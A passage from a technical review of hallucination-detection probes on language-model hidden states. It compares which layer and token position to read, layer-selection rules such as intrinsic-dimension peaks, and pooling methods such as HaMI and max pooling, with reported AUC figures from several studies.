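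The best depth also varied with the task. In the Qwen3 models, the median best depth at the second-to-last token was 68 per cent on trivia, 69 per cent on mathematics and 89 per cent on the medical questions. It varied less with the reading position. At the end-of-question token, the median best layer was the same as in the table for the two smaller models, and 53 instead of 57 for the largest.

Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting back from the output layer instead of using relative depth. Their medians are 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models, even though the largest has more than twice as many layers as the smallest. This would make sense if preparing the next token takes roughly the same number of layers in every model. But grouping the same results by dataset gives distances of 3 to 15 layers. Yocam and colleagues' peaks were 6 layers from the end in the 12-layer model and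 15 to 17 in the others, so the pattern may be specific to Qwen3.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models and found a wider range. The signal peaked 9 per cent of the way through the layers in GPT-2 Small, 25 per cent in Pythia-6.9B, 59 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-410M, it peaked at the starting vector, before the first layer. That vector holds no information about other tokens, so a probe there can hardly detect whether an answer is correct. The paper warns that this result may come from a fault in extracting the activations.

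### The "layer 29" of a 28-layer model

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long texts. They report that probes worked best at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 29 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model has only 28 layers, so "layer 29" may refer to the output layer.

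Liang and Wang don't explain how they number the layers. Common software for running these models returns 29 vectors per token for Qwen2.5-7B, one for the starting vector and one for the output of each of the 28 layers. If they numbered these vectors from 1, layer 29 is the output of the last layer. But they define their search as running from layer 1 to the last layer, $L$, so the number could be a mistake.

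Even if layer 29 is the output layer, the result is weak evidence that the signal peaks there. The search began with three random layers and then made five further attempts, so it tried at most eight layers per model. It also did not look for the best detector alone. It maximised

$$U(l) = w\,\tilde{A}(l) - (1-w)\,\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{lm}}(l),$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is detection performance, $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{lm}}$ is an estimated cost to the model's ability to predict text, and $w$ sets the balance. The formula for the cost rises with the separation between real and invented content at that layer. The search can therefore reject a layer because it separates them well.

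### A plateau more than a peak

Exact layer numbers can make the disagreement look larger than it is. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured AUC across layers in three models for three concepts. AUC hardly changed from three-eighths of the network's depth upward, varying by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept. On PopQA, it stayed within 0.01 of the maximum in LLaMA and Qwen and within 0.03 in Gemma.

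When many layers score almost the same, small random differences determine which ranks first. Yocam and colleagues evaluated their probes on roughly 200 items, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUC of 0.90, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors at neighbouring layers partly cancel in a comparison because the probes are tested on the same items, but an AUC gap of 0.005 between layers 15 and 17 would still be little evidence that one layer is better.

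Lee and colleagues had more data and also found that a broad band of layers worked well. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the best layer was 18, but layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. Across all their models and datasets, a probe on the middle layer averaged 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each case. Choosing the middle layer without looking at any data therefore lowered the average by only about 0.01. The loss would probably be larger in a model like Qwen3-32B, whose best layers are much closer to the end.

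### The cost of the output layer

Wang and colleagues trained probes at every layer of two instruct models on five question-answering datasets. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but it varied considerably between models and datasets. They plot the last layer's AUC without printing its value, so the exact drop in AUC from probing that layer instead of the best one has to come from another source.

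Their results do include figures for very late layers. One of their rules picks the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension (explained below), which on TriviaQA is often near the end of the network. Its AUC was 0.04 to 0.07 lower than that of a rule that stops at an earlier layer. The late-leaning rule scored 0.71 against 0.75 with Llama, and 0.79 against 0.85 with Mistral. With first-sentence truncation, it scored 0.81 against 0.88 with Llama, and 0.82 against 0.88 with Mistral.

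*Streaming Hallucination Detection* shows a smaller decline in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.867 at layer 20 to 0.848 at layer 26, two layers before the output.

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compare other layers directly with the last one in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. They trained a probe at each layer of five models on one dataset and tested it on another, for 20 pairs of datasets. They report AUCs relative to that of their own detector. These ratios imply that in four models, the layer with the best validation score had an AUC roughly 3 to 4 per cent higher than the last layer's. In the fifth, Alpaca-7B, the last layer was very slightly better.

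These results suggest that using a late or final layer typically lowers AUC by a few hundredths. In the 2024 experiment, reading the last generated token instead of the answer lowered AUC by about 0.09 on average, even with the best layer for each position. A researcher with time to change only one of these two defaults should probably change the token.

### Why the signal might fade near the output

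The usual explanation is that the last layer's job is to predict the next token. At "ford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", it has to predict a comma or a full stop, and that choice depends little on whether Hartford is the right city. Middle layers do not feed the prediction directly, so they can hold more abstract information, such as what the sentence is about and how well its parts fit together. In the earliest layers, the model has not yet combined the question with the answer, which would explain why AUC is usually low there.

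*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that intermediate layers gave better detectors than the final one. It proposes that models discard features related to confidence in the last few layers because next-token prediction does not need them. This hypothesis is meant to explain the detector result, so that result can't also confirm it.

The same pattern appears in tasks other than predicting correctness. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a vector to represent the content of a text. Intermediate layers consistently gave stronger features than the last layer. This fits the idea that late layers lose general content as they specialize in predicting the next token, although none of these tasks tested whether a model's answer was right.

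A test with images also fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained probes on an image classifier to classify images from a different collection. Accuracy rose with every layer through the last. The model's training and the probes' task were much the same, so a final layer shaped by the training objective should help the probes. The comparison is suggestive, but vision and language models also differ in their data and design.

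They also looked for abstract content directly. They took the layer that their selection rule picked in Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the three layers on either side, using logistic regression on three tasks unrelated to correctness. The results give the explanation only limited support:

| Task | Three layers earlier | Selected layer | Three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a sentence in which a random word replaces a noun or verb | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
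| Sort news stories into four topics | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| Sort descriptions into 14 categories, such as artist or building | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.775 |

Scores clearly decline in later layers only on the last task, where the highest score, 0.840, came from the layer just before the selected one. On the news task, scores hardly differ between layers. Above all, results from seven neighbouring layers in the middle of a network can't show what happens at its output.

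The same comparison included correctness, and some of those scores change sharply from one layer to the next. On PsiLoQA, AUC was 0.885 at the selected layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. The probe's training was probably unstable at some layers. Each layer adds to a running total, so information is unlikely to vanish in one layer and return in the next, and a sampling error this large is very unlikely with 8,103 test items.

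A lower AUC at the last layer could also mean that the information is still there, but in a form that a small probe can't easily read. Suresh and colleagues compared a linear probe with a more flexible one on the last layer of five models. The two probes' average AUCs differed by no more than 0.01 when trained and tested on greedy responses, and by less than 0.02 when sampled responses were included. The more flexible probe didn't recover much more information, but a probe with far more training data might.

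### Choosing a layer with labelled data

The simplest way to choose a layer is to keep the one that scores best on labelled validation questions, as the 2024 experiment did. One pass of the text through the language model produces the hidden states for all layers, so only the small probes need repeated training. With 5,000 examples, Lee and colleagues scored every layer in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

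If there is too little data to set some aside, cross-validation can use all of it. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the training data into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores layers this way and keeps matched pairs of examples in the same part, so that training on one example can't help the probe classify the other. If several layers tie for the best score, it picks the earliest. The study concerns harmful behaviour rather than wrong answers, but its procedure would work equally well for correctness.

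Wang and colleagues argue that evaluating every layer takes too much computation to be practical, so they looked for rules that can pick a layer with less. Some did badly, including one that picks the layer where different training examples would change the probe in the most similar way. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that rule gave an average AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the best rules. The rule they propose uses only the shape of the hidden states and no labels.

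### Intrinsic dimension and its first peak

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. A point on a curved wire has three coordinates, but one number, its distance along the wire, is enough to locate it, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. Similarly, hidden states with 4,096 numbers can lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions.

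Wang and colleagues estimate this dimension from distances to near neighbours. They collect one hidden state per response at a given layer. For each hidden state $i$, they measure the distance $r_{i,1}$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_{i,2}$ to its second nearest, and take the ratio

$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}} .$$

If the points are spread evenly over a small region of dimension $d$, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. It follows that

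$$\Pr(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln \Pr(\mu > m) = d \,\ln m .$$

The right-hand equation is a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The estimator sorts all the ratios, computes the share that exceeds each value, and fits the line. Setting the probability to one half gives a median ratio of $2^{1/d}$. The second neighbour is therefore typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only about 7 per cent farther in 10 dimensions and about 3.5 per cent farther in 20.

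The estimate often peaks in the middle layers, falls, and then rises to a higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects details of wording that the model needs to predict the next token. This hypothesis motivates their rule, which selects the first "effective" peak instead of the highest.

The rule's candidates are the layers whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of their neighbours. It discards a candidate if the dimension rises at every step within the next $w$ layers and ends above the candidate's own value. It then selects the shallowest remaining candidate, or the shallowest original candidate if none remains.

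Consider an invented model with 12 layers and a window of $w = 3$:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 18 |

The candidates are layers 2, 6 and 11. After layer 2, the next three values rise from 9 to 11 to 14, ending above 10, so the rule discards layer 2. After layer 6, the next three values fall from 16 to 13 to 12, so the rule stops there and selects layer 6. A rule that took the highest value would select layer 11.

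A longer window makes the rule less strict. With $w = 7$, for example, layer 2 would be kept because the values after it do not rise all the way from layer 3 to layer 9. Wang and colleagues used a window of 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest. They found that results changed little over a wide range of windows, except on TriviaQA with truncated responses, where longer windows did noticeably better.

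### How much the rule gains

The main competing method, validation loss, selects the layer whose probe has the lowest average error penalty on 1,000 labelled validation examples. The table gives AUCs for full responses, averaged over five datasets for questions and over two for summaries.

| Model and task | First effective peak | Validation loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 0.7253 | 0.7250 | +0.0003 |
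| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 0.8531 | 0.8457 | +0.0074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.7895 | 0.7853 | +0.0042 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, questions | 0.7542 | 0.7536 | +0.0006 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 0.7061 | 0.7105 | −0.0044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries | 0.6080 | 0.5910 | +0.0170 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summaries | 0.7711 | 0.7116 | +0.0595 |

On questions, the two methods perform almost equally. A difference of 0.0003 is far too small to matter, and even 0.0074 could come from chance in training the probes. The results are also close with first-sentence truncation, where the peak rule scores higher in all five models, but by no more than 0.006. Individual results differ more than the averages, in both directions. For example, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full TriviaQA responses, validation loss gave 0.786 and the peak rule 0.752.

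The rule has a clearer advantage on summaries, especially with Mistral. It may be useful where a probe's validation loss predicts its AUC poorly. The loss penalises badly scaled probabilities as well as bad ranking, so the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUC. A fairer baseline would select the layer by validation AUC, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

The peak rule also saves little time. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 10 seconds on average, compared with 30 for validation loss. The rule needs no labels to choose a layer, but this is less of a benefit because the probe still needs 9,000 labelled examples for training.

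Intrinsic dimension also does not measure the correctness signal. First-sentence truncation raised AUC by much more than a small amount at the selected layers but barely changed their intrinsic dimension. The rule seems to locate a suitable part of the network, but how much the probe can learn there depends on other things, such as the token it reads.

### Combining several layers

Instead of betting on one layer, a detector can use several. Lee and colleagues score every layer by cross-validation and keep the best five, which usually sit next to each other. They train a separate logistic regression on each and average the five probabilities:

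$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}^*} \hat{p}_l .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the set of selected layers and $\hat{p}_l$ is the estimate from layer $l$. The method averaged an AUC of 0.954 over three models and three benchmarks. The best single layer, chosen after seeing the results, reached 0.952, and averaging over all layers gave 0.944. The method beat the best layer in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but never by more than 0.009. Combining layers thus adds little new information. Its main advantage is that it avoids having to guess the best layer and reduces the damage from an unstable probe at any one layer.

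Yocam and colleagues joined the hidden states of the four best layers into one vector. Compared with using a single layer, this raised AUC by 0.001 or 0.002 in two models and lowered it by 0.001 and 0.004 in the other two.

Suresh and colleagues built a more elaborate detector. It treats the hidden states from all layers at the last token as a short sequence and passes them through a small transformer, which can learn how much weight to give each layer. When they trained and tested it on single greedy responses from the same dataset, its average improvement over the better of two last-layer probes ranged from 0.001 to 0.016 across models. These comparisons don't show whether it would beat a well-chosen middle layer. When Lee and colleagues ran it on their own data, it averaged 0.928, below even the plain probe on the middle layer.

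Across 20 pairs of different training and test datasets, the detector with learned layer weights had an AUC 1 to 4 per cent higher than that of the single layer that did best on validation data in four models, but 1.6 per cent lower in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its absolute performance on unfamiliar data can still be poor. In two examples with Llama-7B, detectors trained on general questions had AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.56 when tested on questions about which country a city is in, even though they had learned how to weight the layers.

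### Picking the winner on the test set

Many published scores come from the layer that did best on the test questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, for example, reports each probe's score at the layer with the highest average AUC over three runs. Such a score is too optimistic, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance.

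Suppose 32 layers are equally good and their measured AUCs have independent errors with standard error $s$. On average, the highest measured AUC then exceeds the true value by about $2.07\,s$. With a true AUC of 0.90 and 200 test items split evenly between right and wrong, $s$ is about 0.023 and the excess is nearly 0.05. With 10,000 items, the excess is below 0.01. These are upper estimates, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so their measured AUCs have similar errors.

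Choosing the best layer on the same items used for evaluation inflates results most in small studies. Yocam and colleagues did this with about 200 items, so their AUCs of up to 0.905 may be slightly high. The inflation can be larger if researchers also choose the token position and type of probe this way, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one scores well by chance.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also chose the best layer separately for every method, model and dataset in their main comparison. Doing this for competing methods as well as their own keeps the comparison fairly even, but it can still inflate every score. When they tested how well a detector transfers to new datasets, they always used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because tuning the layer on the target dataset would defeat the purpose of the test. But the transfer tests used the same four datasets as the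 main comparison, so if they chose layer 19 from those earlier results, the choice was not fully independent of the target datasets.

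## Finding the answer tokens in free text

A detector can read the same layer for every response, but the position of the answer varies. The answer comes last in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and first in "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut". Nobody marks the answer when a model is in use, so the detector has to locate it. It can use a language model to copy out the answer, or learn from examples which tokens to read.

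### Having a language model copy out the answer

The extraction prompt that Orgad and colleagues used in their experiment can also run on a new response that has no reference answer. While the model writes the response, the detector saves each token's hidden state at the probe's layer. The extractor then copies the short answer from the response, or writes "NO ANSWER" if there is none. A search finds the copied text in the response, and the probe reads the hidden state saved for the last token of that text.

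If the copied text doesn't occur in the response, the detector can run the extractor again, for up to five attempts in total. Retries help only if the extractor's output varies, because greedy decoding would repeat the same mistake. The search should compare characters, not tokens, because many tokenizers encode "Hartford" differently at the start of a text and after a space. If the answer occurs more than once, the detector needs a fixed rule, such as taking the first occurrence, and the probe's training data must follow it too.

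When models extracted answers from their own TriviaQA responses, the success rate was 0.99 for both base models, 0.96 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.95 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These rates don't measure how often the copied text was actually the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* reports a manual check in which GPT-4o, a much larger model, marked the exact answer tokens with 96.62 per cent accuracy.

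An extraction failure rate of 5 per cent can matter where the answer token has only a small advantage. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's AUC was 0.83 at the answer token and 0.81 at the last generated token. If extraction failed equally often for right and wrong answers, and the detector gave each failed case a random score from its usual range, its AUC would drop from 0.83 to about 0.81, the same as at the last generated token. A second probe, trained on the last generated token, would be a better fallback than a random score.

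"NO ANSWER" cases need a separate policy. The extraction prompt in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* includes a question about which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The sample response is that no Swedish actress did, and the prompt gives "NO ANSWER" as the correct output. Ingrid Bergman won it, so the response is wrong but contains no name for a probe to read. An experiment can drop such responses, but a deployed detector has to score them or pass them to a person.

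### Does extraction need the correct answer?

Wang and colleagues object that exact answer tokens pose a chicken-and-egg problem, because if locating the token requires the correct answer, anyone who could locate it would not need a detector. The success rates above contradict this, because the models reached them without the reference answers. The extractor needs to recognise what the response claims, whether or not the claim is true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* illustrates this with another example in its prompt, a response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. The correct extraction is "Thomas Edison", although the answer is wrong.

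Training a probe requires correctness labels, which usually come from reference answers. This is also true of the probe that Wang and colleagues train, and neither probe needs labels after training.

Their objection to the extra computation of a second language model holds, because every response needs at least one more model call, and more if the copying fails. First-sentence truncation avoids the call but only approximates the answer's position. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small system just to locate answers, which would take less computation than a general language model, but they did not build one.

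A prompt can sometimes make the answer tokens easy to find by fixing the answer's format. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) required models to end mathematical solutions with a number, answer film questions with just the actor's name, and answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. The researchers deleted any end-of-text marker and final full stop, then read the last remaining token. This method takes almost no extra computation and needs no extractor, but it works only where the developer controls the format and the model follows it.

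### Learning the position from whole-response labels

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a detector that learns which tokens to use. HaMI is trained with multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which each label belongs to a group of items instead of a single item. Each response is a group, or "bag", and the hidden states of its tokens are the items. HaMI assumes that a wrong response contains a few tokens that reveal the error and that a correct response contains none.

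A small neural network with 256 hidden units gives each token a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A high score signals an error, the opposite of the probes described so far. For a response of $l$ tokens, HaMI keeps the $k$ highest scores, where

$$k = \lfloor 0.1 \times l \rfloor + 1,$$

and averages them to get the response's score $\bar{s}$. During training, it compares wrong responses with correct ones through a margin loss,

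$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} + \bar{s}_{\text{correct}},$$

which reaches its minimum of 0 when the wrong response scores 1 and the correct one scores 0. A smoothness loss adds $(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$ for neighbouring tokens, so it penalises sudden jumps. Niu and colleagues included it because each token depends on the ones before it, and they expected neighbouring tokens to have similar scores.

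For a 40-token response, $k = 4 + 1 = 5$. Suppose the five highest scores are 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.65 in a wrong response, and 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 in a correct response of the same length. The averages are 0.80 and 0.25, so the margin loss is $1 - 0.80 + 0.25 = 0.45$. Neighbouring tokens with scores of 0.88 and 0.92 add only 0.0016 to the smoothness loss, while neighbouring tokens with scores of 0.20 and 0.65 add about 0.20.

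To reduce the margin loss, training must raise the five scores in the wrong response or lower the five in the correct one. The other 35 tokens in each response affect only the smoothness loss, so they don't shrink the measured gap between the two responses. If those 35 tokens all scored 0.10, averaging over the whole response would give 0.19 for the wrong response and 0.12 for the correct one, reducing the gap from 0.55 to 0.07.

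The choice of $k$ seems to matter little. Niu and colleagues found stable results for fractions from 0 to 0.2. At 0, HaMI uses only the highest-scoring token.

### How HaMI compares with the last token

The full version of HaMI also uses information from outside the hidden states. It samples several responses to the same question, has another language model group them by meaning, and calculates the share $P$ that agree with the response being tested. It then multiplies every hidden state by $1 + P$. The version without this step is a fairer measure of what token selection achieves alone.

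Niu and colleagues tested both versions on about 400 responses per dataset, from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B), and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. The last-token probe in the table is Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

| Model | Dataset | Last-token probe | HaMI, hidden states only | Full HaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.897 |
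| | SQuAD | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.826 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.820 |
| | BioASQ | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | TriviaQA | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.903 |
| | SQuAD | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.837 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| | BioASQ | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.888 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.891 |
| | SQuAD | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.846 |
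| | BioASQ | 0.748 | 0.813 | 0.825 |

Full HaMI beats the last-token probe by 0.048 AUC on average, and the version that uses only hidden states beats it by 0.023. More than half of that smaller gain comes from two of the twelve comparisons, SQuAD and BioASQ with the 70-billion-parameter model. The other ten gains average 0.012. With 400 test responses, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the individual differences are too small to trust, although HaMI scores higher in all twelve.

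Niu and colleagues also compared full HaMI with versions of their detector that read a fixed token. On TriviaQA and SQuAD with the two smaller models, the last-token version's AUC was 0.007 to 0.030 lower than full HaMI's (it scored 0.890 on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example). In three of these four cases, the last-token version still scored higher than HaMI using hidden states alone, so the fixed-token versions probably also used the agreement between samples. If so, choosing the tokens adds about 0.02 to the AUC, and much of full HaMI's advantage over the older probe comes from the extra samples.

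The responses in these four cases averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so $k$ was usually 2 and the last token was never far from the answer. A method for finding the answer should help more in longer responses.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same datasets and models, twice as many training questions for three of the datasets, and thousands of test responses. They found no consistent advantage for HaMI with hidden states only. Its average AUC was about 0.007 higher than that of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.006 higher on Mistral-Nemo and 0.014 lower on LLaMA-3.3-70B. In the two comparisons that had contributed most of HaMI's original gain, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.866 on SQuAD and from 0.748 to 0.900 on BioASQ. The studies differed in labels, data and numerical precision, but HaMI's large original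 gains on the 70-billion-parameter model look more like the result of a weak baseline than of better token selection.

### Does HaMI choose the answer tokens?

Niu and colleagues support this with one illustration marking the two highest-scoring tokens in a wrong response and in a correct one. They observe that the chosen tokens are associated with the exact answer but may be anywhere near it. They did not measure how often the chosen tokens overlap with the answer tokens.

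HaMI's training doesn't require the tokens it selects to overlap with the answer. The labels apply to whole responses, so HaMI can select any token whose hidden state separates wrong responses from correct ones, such as the comma after the answer or the final full stop. The token after the answer carries nearly as strong a correctness signal as the answer itself, so selecting it would hardly affect AUC.

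A proper test would use a language model to extract the answer from each response, then count how often the tokens HaMI selects include an answer token. That count would also need to be compared with chance. In a 40-token response with a two-token answer, five tokens picked at random include at least one answer token 24 per cent of the time.

### Pooling with learned weights

Attention pooling is a softer way to choose tokens. It averages the hidden states of all tokens, as mean pooling does, but learns how much weight to give each one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes the standard design, in which a trained query vector $q$ scores every token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier reads the weighted average:

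$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top h_j)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\!\Bigl(w^\top \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b\Bigr).$$

Training adjusts $q$, $w$ and $b$ together. If the hidden states at answer tokens share a recognisable feature, training can make $q$ favour those tokens without anyone marking where they are.

Suresh and colleagues tested attention pooling as a way to detect wrong answers. They applied it to the last 20 tokens at every layer and compared it with their own detector, which reads only the last token but combines all layers. Attention pooling did slightly better on questions from the training dataset and clearly worse on other datasets. The learned weights may reflect where answers tend to appear in the training dataset, which would not carry over to others.

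The largest reported gain from attention pooling came from applying it to the prompt's tokens, before the model had responded. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), AUC was up to 0.23 higher than with a linear probe. This supports learned weights over uniform ones for judging a question, but because the text contained no answer, it doesn't show whether they help find one.

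The softmax gives an important token less weight as the text gets longer. Suppose the query vector scores one token at 5 and every other token at 0. The high-scoring token gets 79 per cent of the weight in a 40-token response, but only 13 per cent in a text of 1,000 tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes that detect harmful content, found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long inputs. To address this, the study used the single highest-scoring token for each attention head instead of a weighted average.

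### Taking the maximum

The simplest version of max pooling scores each token with a linear probe and keeps the highest score. One strong token can therefore determine the result, however long the response is. But longer responses also have more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of triggering one, a correct 40-token response would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms are not independent, but a threshold set on short responses could still be too low for long ones.

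One method in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) averages the token scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average, a compromise between the maximum and the mean. This should suit answers that span several tokens, although the study used it to detect high-stakes conversations, not wrong answers.

Fujikawa and Sato take the maximum separately for each of 256 learned features. If two tokens have feature values of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), the result is (0.9, 0.6), which combines evidence from both. A linear classifier then reads the combined vector. In symbols, with $W_j$ as the weights for feature $j$,

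$$v_j = \max_i \,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j^\top h_i), \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top v),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $\hat{p}$ is here the probability of an error. The table gives their AUCs, averaged over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ. The models had to answer in a single sentence.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | LLaMA-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, probe after Orgad and colleagues | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
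| Last token, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HaMI, hidden states only | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Full HaMI | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean of learned features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The maximum scored higher than the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Both used the same kind of network and the same tuning budget, so the difference is probably due to how the tokens were combined. The maximum's average gains over the better of the two last-token probes for each model were 0.042, 0.033 and 0.010. It scored lower than both last-token probes on BioASQ with the largest model.

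The order of operations also matters. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw hidden states before applying the network, it did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations. A single number in a hidden state means little by itself, and taking maximums first mixes numbers from different tokens before the network can detect a pattern within any one of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a related problem with simpler probes for other concepts, where a direction trained at the last token gave worse results when applied to every token and scored by the maximum. A probe intended for max pooling should therefore be trained on all the tokens it will score.

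Other comparisons are less favourable to the maximum. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicted correctness from how widely each attention head spreads its attention. Averaging over the answer tokens was best or tied for best, and taking the maximum scored within about 0.02 of it. The paper had already restricted the input to the answer, so less irrelevant text diluted the average. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the mean over response tokens and the last response token performed about equally well on familiar data, but the mean performed better on unfamiliar data. A token picked at random from the response was about as robust as the last one.

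The maximum gained most on LongFact, which asks for long, detailed answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it beat the two last-token probes by 0.07 to 0.22. But each response contains many claims, so the result is better evidence that reading many positions helps than that the maximum can find a single answer. The training sets for the two larger models also contained only 69 and 35 wrong responses.

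Neither Niu and colleagues nor Fujikawa and Sato compared their methods with a probe at the exact answer tokens. Both used the last generated token as their fixed-position baseline, even for the probe that Fujikawa and Sato adopted from the 2024 study. Their results therefore can't show whether learned token selection works as well as answer extraction. A simple test would be to extract the answers from the same responses, train a probe at each answer's last token, and add its AUC to the table above.

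### Labels and computation

All these methods can train on one correctness label per response, without anyone marking the answer tokens, unlike detectors that train on a separate label for every named entity. Fujikawa and Sato used up to 4,000 responses per short-answer dataset, labelled by GPT-5 mini. On a separate set of questions, GPT-5 mini's labels agreed with human labels 95.3 per cent of the time.

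Methods that learn which tokens to use have more weights to fit. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, logistic regression at one token has 4,097 weights. Attention pooling has roughly twice as many, and feature-wise max pooling has about a million. Fujikawa and Sato's max-pooling detector still trained in 140 to 220 seconds on one graphics processor, not counting the time to generate and label the responses.

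To score a response, pooling and the basic version of HaMI need the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. The model already computes these, and 40 tokens take up only about 164,000 numbers. Once it had the hidden states, the max-pooling detector scored between 2,564 and 5,273 responses per second. Full HaMI scored fewer than 0.3 per second because it has to sample further responses and compare their meanings. Niu and colleagues put this delay at 7.6 seconds per question for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 46.1 seconds for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Extraction is slower than max-pooling but faster than full HaMI, since it usually takes one short model call and no further responses to the question.

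## Other models, long texts and step-by-step reasoning

The 2024 maps cover four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, answering mostly short-answer questions. Later studies have tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, texts of many paragraphs and long chains of reasoning. Many of these studies fixed the token or the layer in advance, so a good result does not confirm that their choice was the best one.

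### Coverage by model family and size

Three recent studies cover more models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on names, dates and citations in long texts. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed answers inside reasoning traces, the long working a reasoning model writes before its reply. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning traces to predict whether the final answer would be right. The table shows which studies compared several positions or layers and which assumed one.

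| Study | Models | Token position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, base and instruct | Compared, including the answer token | Compared |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B to 8B), Mistral-7B | Compared the last token with the end of the first sentence | Compared |
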